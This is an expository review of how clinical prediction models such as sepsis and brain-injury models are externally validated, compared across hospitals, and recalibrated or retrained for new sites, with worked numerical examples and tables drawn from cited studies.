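Most published models have had far less scrutiny than Epic's. A registry of cardiovascular prediction models at Tufts Medical Center listed 1,382 models published between 1990 and March 2015. By March 2017, these models had been externally validated 2,030 times, including by their own developers, but 807 of them (58%) had never been externally validated. The newest models had had little time to be validated, and some may have been validated since.

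About half of the models with any validation had only one, while EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, had 94, with C-statistics ranging from 0.48 to 0.90. About half of all validations reported a measure of calibration, and 86% of the models had no calibration result from outside their original data.

Models lost more discrimination when the new patients were less like the original ones. The median loss was 4% in closely related populations and 17% in distantly related ones, as a share of how far the original C-statistic was above 0.5. Validations published in the same paper as the model also had better results than those done by a separate team, possibly because the data were more similar and the developers had an interest in a good result.

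Outside researchers often can't test a model. Gulati and colleagues could match only 63 of 195 models to a trial, because the trials lacked some of the inputs or the original papers did not describe the models in enough detail.

Most evaluations of sepsis models use past records and a chosen period before onset, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis.

Citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Paige Nong and others, Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. A hospital that did so might keep the threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for a first evaluation of the new model. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 flagged 60% of sepsis cases, so a threshold of 25 would miss more of them. At Emory, a threshold of 37 flagged 60%, so a threshold of 25 would flag more cases but also send more false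 alarms.

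## Methods for finding out whether a model transports, and why not

A hospital can check a model before using it, starting with its own past records. It can compare its patients with those used to develop the model, compare how each site measures the inputs, and then work out how much of any change in accuracy comes from differences between the patients. Developers who have records from several hospitals can also test the model at each hospital in turn while building it.

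### Step 1: compare the patients

Researchers usually compare sites with a table of characteristics such as average age, share of men and outcome frequency. The table shows each difference separately, but not whether the differences matter in combination. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose two summaries of the overall difference.

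Researchers can compare the patients at two sites in two ways. The first is to pool the patients and fit a membership model, a regression that predicts which site each patient came from using the original model's inputs and the outcome. If its C-statistic is near 0.5, the two groups are almost indistinguishable. The second is to compare the mean and standard deviation of the original model's linear predictor at each site. A wider spread should make patients easier to rank, and a difference in means shows that the model predicts more outcomes at one site than at the other.

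Debray and colleagues tried both on a model for leg-vein clots, developed with data from 1,295 primary care patients. Its eight inputs included whether the patient's D-dimer was abnormal.

| | Original data | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Hospital |
| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership model's C-statistic | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
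| Clot model's C-statistic | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Study 1's patients closely resembled the original ones, so Debray and colleagues regard it as a test of reproducibility. The other two studies tested transportability. The linear predictor varied more among their patients, which raised the C-statistic.

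However, predicted risks could be wrong even when patients were similar. In study 1, the true odds of a clot were 41% lower than predicted, while in study 3 they were 1.9 times the predicted odds. Neither summary can detect a cause that isn't in the data, such as an unrecorded symptom. The comparison also did not include each laboratory's D-dimer assay and cut-off, which affect which results count as "abnormal".

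The two summaries can disagree. A membership model will easily separate two hospitals that report an input in different units, or that differ in something the original model gives little weight to. The linear predictor reflects each difference only to the extent that it affects the prediction. A membership model with many variables can also overfit.

Both methods need data from the original patients, which developers often don't share. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor. If those figures are also missing, reviewers can grade similarity from the published descriptions. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model*, a review of brain injury models, compares the setting, the inclusion criteria, and how and when researchers assessed the outcome, but not how they measured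 the inputs.

Some evidence suggests that a model is better calibrated at centres whose patients resemble those it was built on. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, built models at one centre and tested them at others, using six groups of patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The more the groups differed in inputs and outcomes, the larger the calibration error, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients treated by surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A simpler measure, the gap in average outcome, predicted the error about as well. The comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same six groups, and the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

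### Step 2: compare the measurements

The next check is a list of how each site measures each input. Most of it has to come from the laboratory or from people who know the wards, because patient records seldom name the analyser. For the lactate input of the two-value model, the list would look like this:

| Item | What to find out | What a mismatch would do |
|---|---|---|
| Assay | Analyser, reagent, and blood from an artery or a vein | Shift, stretch or add noise to the values |
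| Unit and code | Unit of each result, and every local code for lactate | Multiply the values, or make results disappear |
| Reference range | Limits in use, and when they last changed | Change any "high" flag or scaled value |
| Ordering rate | Share of patients tested, and the death rate among tested and untested patients | Change what a missing or normal result implies |
| Timing | Hours from arrival to the first result, and between results | Change what "first" or "latest" lactate means |

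Some mismatches come from people rather than instruments. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with an ovarian tumour, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. For each input, researchers calculated how much of the variation came from systematic differences between clinicians, after allowing for the type of tumour. The share was about 20% for whether a woman used hormonal therapy. A follow-up survey suggested that this was because some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others and because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. The same calculation would work for differences between laboratories, provided that the patients are comparable.

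Researchers can also test whether a model relies on these local habits. One model detected hip fractures on X-rays with a C-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the C-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the priority of the order and other features of the process, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Some of that last drop may reflect the loss of real medical information, since doctors mark a scan as urgent when they suspect a fracture. But a model that depends on order priority may lose accuracy at a hospital that uses priorities differently.

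### Step 3: find the C-statistic the patients would allow

A model's C-statistic can be lower at a new site because the patients there are more similar to one another or because the model's weights are wrong. To tell which, researchers calculate the C-statistic the model would have at that site if all its predicted risks were correct, as Gulati's group did for cardiovascular models. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) call this the model-based concordance in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*.

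Calculating the model-based C-statistic requires only the predicted risks. Suppose three patients have risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. If those risks are right, the chance that the first patient has the outcome and the second doesn't is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.45 and 0.05 for the first and third patients, and 0.18 and 0.08 for the second and third. The chances of a correct ranking add up to 1.03 and all six chances add up to 1.26, so the model-based C-statistic is 1.03 / 1.26 = 0.82. With risks of 30%, 20% and 10%, it would be 0.70.

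An observed C-statistic close to this figure means that the patients explain the change. A gap means that the inputs are related to the outcome more weakly, or more strongly, than the model assumes. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, illustrate this with a one-input model that has a C-statistic of 0.740 where it was built:

| New site | Observed C-statistic | Model-based C-statistic |
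|---|---|---|
| Same patients, same relation to the outcome | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Patients half as varied | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Relation half as strong | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The observed figure is the same in the second and third rows, but the model is wrong only in the third. Comparing the whole ROC curves, not just the areas under them, can also reveal miscalibration that a calibration slope misses. In one simulation with 1,000 patients, the predicted risks were wrong in an S-shaped pattern that left the slope unchanged. The standard test of intercept and slope detected the problem 22% of the time, while a test based on the ROC curves detected it more than 99% of the time.

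### The brain injury example

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) applies this to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its inputs are age, a score for how well the patient can move, and whether the pupils react to light. The C-statistic was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. The table shows seven of these studies. The "refitted" column gives the C-statistic after re-estimating the weights on the new patients.

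| Study | Observed | Model-based | Refitted | Change due to patients | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIUS | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

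Nieboer and colleagues conclude that patient mix mainly explains the change in the C-statistic in TIUS, PEG and SLIN. The C-statistic fell in six of the 14 studies, but SLIN is the only one of the six where most of the fall is explained by patients being more similar to one another. In four of the other five, the patients were more varied than the original ones, so patient mix alone should have raised the C-statistic.

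A C-statistic can stay stable even when a model's weights no longer fit. In HIT I it went from 0.71 to 0.72 because the patients were more varied, which offset the loss from the poorly fitting weights. Refitting the weights would have raised it to 0.79. In PHARMOS, refitting recovers only 0.02, so most of the loss came from the three inputs being less informative there. Either noisier measurement or better treatment of the patients with the worst signs could cause this, and the figures are not enough to distinguish between them.

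The classification of some studies is debatable. In the TCDB study, the observed C-statistic was 0.02 above the model-based one, and Nieboer and colleagues take this as a sign of wrong weights. The gap in PEG was the same size, but they attribute the change there to the patients. The original C-statistic had an interval from 0.67 to 0.74, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

They also tested a shortcut proposed by other researchers, which shuffles patients between the two sites and checks whether the C-statistic at the new site is unusually low. The test flagged SLIN, although the model's weights were adequate there, and did not flag HIT I, where they were inadequate. A single test on the C-statistic cannot separate two causes that may cancel out.

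Step 3 depends on step 2. Noise in an input widens the spread of the linear predictor, so the new patients look more varied and the model-based C-statistic rises, while the observed C-statistic falls. A noisy analyser would therefore look like wrong weights in the model.

### Attributing a drop to particular causes

More general methods work with any measure of accuracy and divide the loss among several changes. A common one gives more weight to the original patients who resemble those at the new site, then recalculates the model's accuracy on the reweighted data. The resulting change in accuracy is due to the different mix of inputs, and the remaining loss is due to a different relation between inputs and outcome. This works only if the original data include every kind of patient seen at the new site.

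The share of the loss assigned to each cause can depend on the order of the calculation. In the one-input example, the two changes together lowered the C-statistic by 0.156. Counting the change in patients first assigns 0.099 to that change and 0.057 to the weaker relation. Counting the weaker relation first reverses the two figures. Some methods average over every possible order, which here assigns 0.078 to each change. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is a convention for dividing the loss and does not show what caused it.

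None of these methods can isolate the effect of a change of assay, because the change alters both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. To measure that effect, researchers have to correct for the difference between the assays, using samples measured with both, and see how much accuracy the model regains.

### Step 4: leave out one hospital at a time

In internal-external cross-validation, developers with data from, say, ten hospitals fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. They then fit the final model on all ten. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, prefer this method to setting aside one region as a test set. It uses all the data and gives ten test results instead of one.

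Ordinary cross-validation splits patients at random, so every hospital appears in both the training and the test data. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) compares random splitting with leaving out whole sources, using heart tracings from several sources. Random splitting consistently overestimated accuracy at a new source. Leaving out whole sources gave almost unbiased estimates, though they varied more.

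That variation is a large part of what a hospital needs to know. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) predicted death within 14 days of a stroke, using patients from five countries in a large trial. Accuracy was on average only 0.012 lower in a country left out of training than in new patients from the training countries, and the interval for the difference included zero (−0.051 to 0.028). But with 5,000 training patients, the expected C-statistic was 0.78 (interval 0.73 to 0.83) in the training countries and 0.77 (0.67 to 0.88) in a new one, so the interval was about twice as wide for the new country. These patients were in a trial with a common protocol, so routine records might well show a larger gap.

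A model's calibration can vary between hospitals even when its discrimination does not. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* describes a model that predicts complications in babies who grow too slowly in the womb. When researchers left out each hospital in turn, chance could explain all the variation in the C-statistic and the calibration slope. But chance could not explain 83% of the variation in whether predicted risks were too high or too low overall, which was mostly due to one small hospital.

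This method is less reliable for small hospitals. Van Klaveren and colleagues simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, about 31 of whom had the outcome. A hospital's estimated C-statistic was typically off by 0.047. Borrowing information from the other hospitals cut the error to 0.028, but it also pulled the estimates for unusual hospitals towards the average. The hospital where the model performed worst had a true C-statistic of 0.66 and an average estimate of 0.72, so the correction partly hid the model's poor performance there.

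Leaving out hospitals also cannot show how a model performs at a type of hospital missing from the data. Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, point out that a model tested this way among one country's specialist hospitals will probably work at other specialist hospitals there, but may not work at general hospitals or abroad. They reviewed 50 cardiovascular models built on data from several centres. The analysis ignored differences between centres for 39 of the models, and the type of centre was not described for 23.

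### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital may want to know how well a model will perform there before it has any outcomes of its own. The original hospital may also lack outcomes for some patients, when the outcome is a test result and doctors tested only some of them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses both problems together.

In an invented example, the original hospital has 800 mild and 200 severe patients, and doctors test 10% of the mild ones and 90% of the severe ones. The model's average error is 0.10 in mild patients and 0.30 in severe ones. At the new hospital, half the patients are severe, so the true average error there is 0.20.

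| Correction to the tested patients' average | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| For who was tested | 0.14 |
| For the new hospital's patients | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Both corrections can be made by weighting each tested patient by how much more common such patients are at the new hospital, divided by the chance that doctors would have tested them. Ulichney and Coston combine these weights with a second model that predicts the first model's error for each kind of patient, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the second model.

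Researchers trained a model on one eICU hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes, so the true error was known, their estimate was the least biased of the four they compared. They then used real outcomes, such as a raised troponin, which are recorded only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For some outcomes, the estimated error was well above the error among tested patients at the original hospital, but nobody could check the estimate without results for the untested patients.

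The method makes four assumptions. The first two are that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, and that the original hospital has patients like those at the new one. The other two are less likely to hold here. The third is that testing does not depend on the outcome among patients with the same recorded data, but doctors often order a test because of something they noticed and did not record. The fourth is that patients with the same recorded data have the same risk at both hospitals, which fails if the hospitals use different assays or treat patients differently. In simulations that broke either of the last two assumptions, the bias grew with the size of the violation. The estimate is therefore most useful when the hospitals differ mainly in patient mix.

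### What validation can establish

Researchers disagree about what this testing is for. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever finally validated, because an external test shows performance only at one place and time. Even good results at dozens of sites would not guarantee a good result at the next. They reject pass marks such as a C-statistic above 0.7. They also question journals that require an external validation in every paper about a new model, because developers may report whichever site gives a good result. Data from Bertsimas and colleagues support the general point, since a good result may show only that the second site resembled the first.

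Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, object to requiring that a model work everywhere. They argue that this requirement often produces a model that is mediocre at many sites, and that it discards information about local practice that helps with prediction. In their example, hospital A builds a model that predicts a contagious bowel infection, and a prospective study there shows that it helps to prevent outbreaks. The model fails at hospital B, which has no programme to limit antibiotic use. The researchers see no reason for A to stop using it, and B could build its own model with the same method. They make an exception for research into the disease itself, where local practice should not influence the result.

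In a 2023 commentary, Youssef and others proposed replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards.

Local testing addresses a hospital's most pressing question, whether the model works there, but it requires many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. If 5% of patients have it, that means 2,000 to 4,000 patients, which a small hospital may take years to see. Its assays or treatments may change in that time.

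The other is that a local test cannot reveal what the model depends on. Hospital A's model would pass every local test until A ended its antibiotic programme, but its failure at B showed A the problem in advance. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation important but often neglected. Alpers and Westphal estimate that only 13.9% of the abstracts published on clinical prediction models in 2025 described an external validation.

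The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before use and monitoring afterwards, and Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from many centres can show that a model generalises. They disagree over whether a hospital needs evidence from elsewhere to use a model that works on its own patients. It probably doesn't if it built the model itself and monitors it closely. Results from many sites are more useful to a hospital choosing a commercial model, because they show how far its own result might differ from the advertised one.

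Alpers and Westphal suggest that researchers state exactly what a validation tests, such as performance next year at the same hospitals or in a new country. The remaining difference between the test and the intended use is the validation gap. They read 90 papers from 2021 in full, and 50 specified the kind of transfer being tested.

### What the reporting standards ask about measurement

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, authors should define every input, including how and when it was measured, and describe any differences between the development and test data in setting, eligibility, inputs and outcome. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies, to check whether researchers defined and assessed the inputs similarly for all patients. A companion checklist for data from several hospitals or studies, *Transparent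 reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, adds that authors should report how accuracy varies between those hospitals or studies.

These standards cover medicine as a whole, and authors can interpret "how measured" loosely. "Serum creatinine, first value within 24 hours" looks complete but omits whether the laboratory used the Jaffe or the enzymatic method. The European checklist for laboratory medicine covers the method, analyser and reagent, so that answer would fall short of it.

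## Methods for restoring accuracy at a new hospital

A hospital that finds a model inaccurate on its own patients can often repair it instead of building a new one. The repairs differ most in how much data they need from the hospital. Some depend only on choices developers make before releasing the model, while the most thorough need hundreds or thousands of local patients with recorded outcomes.

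| Method | What the new hospital supplies | Differences it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or modelling test orders | Nothing | Test ordering, in part |
| Training on many hospitals | Nothing | Any of the four, if a training hospital resembles the new one |
| Converting units and assays | Laboratory details, samples tested by both methods | Measurement |
| Scaling results to local limits or averages | Reference ranges or past results | Measurement and reference ranges |
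| Correcting the intercept | Dozens of outcomes | Risks that are too high or too low overall, whatever the source |
| Correcting the slope as well | 100 or more outcomes | Risks that are too extreme, for example because of noisy measurement |
| Retraining | Hundreds to thousands of patients | All four, except for information that the local data lack |

### Test orders: drop them, keep them or model them

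Developers often give a model missing-value indicators, which are extra inputs that equal 1 if a test has no result and 0 if it has one. Leaving them out seems safer because ordering habits vary between hospitals. Some argue for keeping them because experts also consider whether a test was ordered, but a doctor who changes hospitals soon learns the new routine, whereas a model keeps its old weights.

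Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, worked out when a change in testing habits matters. The best prediction for a patient with an untested lactate is an average over the values that the lactate could have had:

prediction = sum over possible lactates of (risk at that lactate × probability of that lactate, given the recorded data and the fact that nobody tested it)

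If a hospital changes only whom it tests, only the probabilities in this formula can change. Suppose hospital A tests everyone over 65, hospital B tests everyone with a fever, and the model's inputs include age and temperature. Knowing that a patient wasn't tested then doesn't improve a lactate estimate based on age and temperature. Statisticians call such missing results ignorable, and the best prediction is the same at both hospitals. But if doctors at A test patients who look unwell, and their appearance isn't recorded, untested patients have lower lactates than expected from their records. How much lower depends on A's testing habits, so the best prediction at B will usually be different.

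The theorem describes an ideal model, but real models are trained on limited data. Rockenschaub's group therefore simulated 100,000 training patients with 50 inputs and half of the values missing, then tested the models on data with a quarter of the values missing or none. When the missingness was ignorable, a model with missingness indicators was only slightly less stable than a model without indicators that used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times with plausible values.

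The results were very different when the chance of a test depended on the outcome, as it would if doctors could sense who was going to deteriorate. Before ordering habits changed, the model with indicators did better than the true formula applied to complete data. Afterwards, it often did worse than predicting the average for everyone. One version of multiple imputation was among the least accurate methods before the change but kept its accuracy afterwards. A developer who chooses between models using only the first hospital's data will therefore tend to pick the one most vulnerable to a change in ordering.

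This research also questions the common practice of using the outcome to help estimate missing values in training data. The practice gives unbiased weights, but nobody knows the outcome when the model makes a prediction, so the software has to fill in missing values differently at that point. This creates a mismatch even if doctors' habits never change.

Data from a new hospital can help developers correct a model even before any outcomes are available. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2023), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, show that if the records mark which values are missing, a change in missingness reduces to covariate shift, which developers can correct by reweighting the training patients. Rockenschaub's group adds the condition that the missingness be ignorable. The problem is harder when records don't mark missing values. For example, a patient without a diabetes code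 may not have diabetes, or may have it without anyone having entered the code.

The third option, from Jeanselme and colleagues, is to predict test ordering as well as the outcome. Their neural network takes 21 laboratory tests from the first day of intensive care and learns to predict survival, which tests will come next and when. They trained one copy on weekday admissions to the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data and another on weekend admissions, then tested both on the same weekend patients. The difference in C-statistic between the two copies measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is used in a new setting.

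| How the model treats test orders | Average difference in C-statistic |
|---|---|
| Predicts them along with survival | 0.011 |
| Uses gaps and times as ordinary inputs | 0.011 |
| Ignores them (three versions) | 0.015–0.016 |
| Counts the tests | 0.017 |
| Lets old results fade with time | 0.020 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring test orders makes models less transportable. Their evidence is weak because each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is larger than most of the differences in the table. Still, the results show no benefit from dropping the orders. The theory behind the method also assumes very small changes in the data, and they acknowledge that this is unlikely when a model moves between medical settings.

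Whichever option developers choose, a model's uncertainty estimates may be wrong for patients with unusually full or sparse records. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes that should include the true one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. You, Ou and Shi found in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* that in GOSSIS, an intensive care dataset, the sets included the true outcome for 90% of patients overall but only 82% of those with few missing values. Calibrating the sets separately for patients with different amounts of missing data can narrow this gap if each group is large enough.

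### Training on several hospitals

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues used 334,812 intensive care stays from MIMIC, eICU, HiRID and an Amsterdam database to train and test neural networks that predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. A model's C-statistic fell by as much as 0.21 when the model was applied to a different database. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the best model trained on a single database, with exceptions for kidney injury. Training on several databases is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which single database would suit it best.

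The researchers suggest that pooling data from several hospitals works because it raises the chance that at least one training hospital resembles the new one. If so, pooling can help with any of the four differences, but only if some training hospital has similar patients, test-ordering habits and assays. Pooled models also often overestimated risk, so a hospital would still have to recalibrate them.

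A model's C-statistic can hold steady at a new hospital even though a model trained there would perform better. The eICU sepsis model scored 0.749 on its own data and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 there. For this reason, the researchers advise training a local model for comparison when there are enough patients.

They also tested five training methods meant to make a model ignore the peculiarities of each site and rely on relationships that hold at all the training hospitals. The table shows C-statistics for kidney injury with ordinary pooling and with two of these methods, VREx and GroupDRO. VREx penalises a model whose errors are larger on some training databases than on others, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the databases where the model does worst.

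| Database left out for testing | Ordinary pooling | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| HiRID (Bern) | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| eICU | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC (Boston) | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

The largest gain came from VREx in Bern, but VREx did much worse than ordinary pooling everywhere else. GroupDRO was never significantly worse, but it was significantly better in only two of 12 comparisons. None of the five methods was consistently better than ordinary pooling. One likely reason is that three training databases are too few to show which relationships will hold at a fourth. Another is that records alone may not show whether a relationship comes from the disease or from local care, as with the invented sepsis data, which had two possible explanations.

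Pooling can also fail when the outcome depends on the hospital. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, models built on a large multi-hospital database predicted whether children would need intensive care. They did substantially worse at a single hospital, where models built the same way on local data did very well. This is probably because a child's move to intensive care depends on available beds and nurses and on local rules, as well as on illness.

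### Making the inputs comparable

Rockenschaub's group had to harmonise the four databases before pooling them, giving each variable the same name, unit and definition in all four. A hospital that receives a finished model has to harmonise its own data in the same way, but doesn't need outcome data to do so.

Once a hospital knows which unit a result is in, it can convert the result exactly. For haemoglobin A1c, for example, mmol/mol = 10.93 × percentage − 23.5, so 6.5% becomes about 48 mmol/mol.

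To convert results between assays, the laboratory tests the same samples with both methods and fits a line through the pairs of results. It then uses the line to estimate what the method used for the training data would have measured in new samples, even if the local method is more accurate. For a model trained on green-dye albumin results, the transplant centre that changed dyes would add about 0.56 g/dL to its purple-dye results.

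The fitted line corrects constant and proportional differences, but not the scatter around it. In the Romanian comparison of creatinine methods, individual patients' results would still be off by up to about 10% after removing the average difference. A line fitted to one kind of patient may also be wrong for another, just as the INR works well for patients on warfarin but poorly for those with liver disease.

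Without paired samples, a hospital can divide each result by its reference range. This helps if the limits differ because the assays do, but creates a false difference if only the limits differ. Alternatively, the hospital can subtract its own average from each result and divide by its standard deviation. This removes constant offsets and scaling differences between assays without requiring knowledge of the assays, but it also removes real differences between the hospitals' patients.

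Suppose lactate averages 2.0 mmol/L at the hospital that built the two-value model and 3.0 at the new one, with a standard deviation of 1.0 at both. After scaling, a new patient with a lactate of 3.0 counts as average, like a patient with 2.0 at the first hospital. If that patient's creatinine is 1.5, scaling lowers the predicted risk from 21% to 14%. The lower figure is right if the new machine reads 1.0 too high. But the lactate results would look the same if the new hospital's patients were sicker, and then 21% would be right and the scaled model would underestimate the risk of every patient there.

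Differences in test ordering can distort local scaling too. In the invented example of two hospitals with identical patients, recorded lactates were higher where doctors tested on suspicion than where a protocol required the test, so after local scaling the same result would look ordinary at the first hospital and high at the second. Local scaling is safest for tests that nearly every patient has, at hospitals with similar patients.

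### Correcting the intercept and slope

A hospital that has outcomes for some of its own patients can use them to correct the predicted risks directly, which statisticians call model updating. The smallest update changes only the model's constant. Suppose the two-value model predicts 120 deaths among 1,000 past patients, of whom 80 died. The statistician finds the number that, when added to every patient's linear predictor, makes the predicted deaths add up to 80. Here it is −0.52, so the constant changes from −4.0 to −4.52.

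| Patients | Original risk | Predicted deaths | Corrected risk | Predicted deaths after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 5% | 35 | 3.0% | 21 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 13.0% | 26 |
| 100 | 45% | 45 | 32.8% | 33 |

For the patient with a lactate of 3.0 and a creatinine of 1.5, the linear predictor falls from −1.3 to −1.82 and the predicted risk from 21% to 14%. The shortcut of comparing only the average risks, 12% and 8%, gives a correction of −0.45, with which the model would still predict about 85 deaths.

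An intercept correction fully repairs a constant measurement error in a logistic regression, such as a creatinine method that always reads 0.2 mg/dL high. It also repairs a difference in treatment or severity that changes everyone's odds by the same factor. Otherwise it can correct the total number of predicted events while leaving individual risks wrong. For example, the model that used only whether doctors ordered a lactate test predicted far too many deaths at the protocol hospital. An intercept correction would make it predict the right number, but it would give untested patients a risk of 0.3% when their true risk was 2%.

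The next step is to estimate the slope too, so that the corrected linear predictor is a + b × the original. This can fix risks that are too extreme because of noise or overfitting. If b is positive, patients keep the same order, so the C-statistic doesn't change. Raising it requires new weights, as in the HIT I brain injury study.

How many patients an update needs depends on how precisely the hospital has to know a and b. If p is each patient's corrected risk, the 95% margin of error for the intercept is about

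1.96 / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all patients)

The sum grows with the number of patients, so four times as many patients halve the margin. A similar formula, which also takes account of how much the linear predictor varies, gives the margin for the slope. For a hospital with the three risk groups above, the margins are:

| Patients | Deaths | Margin for the intercept | Margin for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
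| 100 | 8 | ±0.77 | ±0.69 |
| 250 | 20 | ±0.49 | ±0.44 |
| 1,000 | 80 | ±0.24 | ±0.22 |
| 2,500 | 200 | ±0.15 | ±0.14 |

With eight deaths, a correction of −0.52 could easily be due to chance. With 20 deaths, the hospital could consider changing the intercept, but a true slope of 1 could still produce an estimate of 0.8. These margins of error are consistent with the rule of thumb that a validation needs 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. The exact numbers depend on how widely the patients' risks vary.

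Refitting all the weights is the most demanding update, because each weight has its own margin of error. It is also the only update that can reduce the weight of a single noisy input or change what a missing test implies. When Pike removed measurements from intensive care records, retraining restored the benefit of measurement patterns, while recalibration recovered only some of it.

### Retraining on local patients

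Transfer learning is a middle option between correcting two numbers and training a new model from scratch. It starts from the old model's weights and adjusts them with local data. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested it at four English hospital trusts, using models that detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs. They trained a neural network at each trust, then tried it at the other three unchanged, with a new threshold for calling a patient positive, and after transfer learning.

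They assumed that the trusts could not share data or the settings used to prepare the inputs, so they scaled each test trust's results using that trust's own average and standard deviation. Even the "unchanged" models were therefore partly adapted to the test trust. The middle four columns of the table show average results for the models from the other three trusts. They set every threshold with the aim of detecting 85% of COVID-19 cases.

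| Trust | C-statistic, unchanged | C-statistic, transfer learning | Cases detected, unchanged | Cases detected, new threshold | C-statistic, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 76% | 80% | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67% | 79% | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71% | 88% | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86% | 86% | 0.902 |

Transfer learning had the best C-statistic of the three ways of reusing a model, but the gains were only 0.007 to 0.020. The new threshold didn't change the C-statistic because it doesn't alter the predictions. At Birmingham, however, it raised the share of cases detected by 17 percentage points, while also producing more false positives. Much of the practical loss therefore came from where the threshold was set.

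The transfer used half of each trust's training patients, and the local models used all of them. At Portsmouth, the transfer used about 11,400 patients instead of 22,700, and the resulting model's C-statistic was 0.013 lower than the local model's. Bedfordshire was the only trust where the borrowed models beat the local one. It also had by far the least data, with about 350 patients for the transfer and 700 for the local model. The Bedfordshire result is uncertain because only 29 patients in its test set had COVID-19.

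The study shows little about which differences between hospitals the transfer corrected. Yang and colleagues list patients, data processing and makes of analyser as possible causes. They had left out blood gas and clotting tests, partly because not every patient has them, which already removed some of the differences in test ordering.

*Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift* reaches a less favourable verdict on fine-tuning, the usual form of transfer learning. It covers 216,536 stays in HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and compares strategies according to how many local stays are available:

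- **Fewer than 8,000 or more than 32,000 stays:** retraining, or merging the local and outside data and training on both, did best.
- **8,000 to 32,000 stays:** supervised domain adaptation did best. This trains on both sets of data while pushing the network to represent patients from the two sites similarly.
- **Any number of stays:** fine-tuning did worse than these alternatives.

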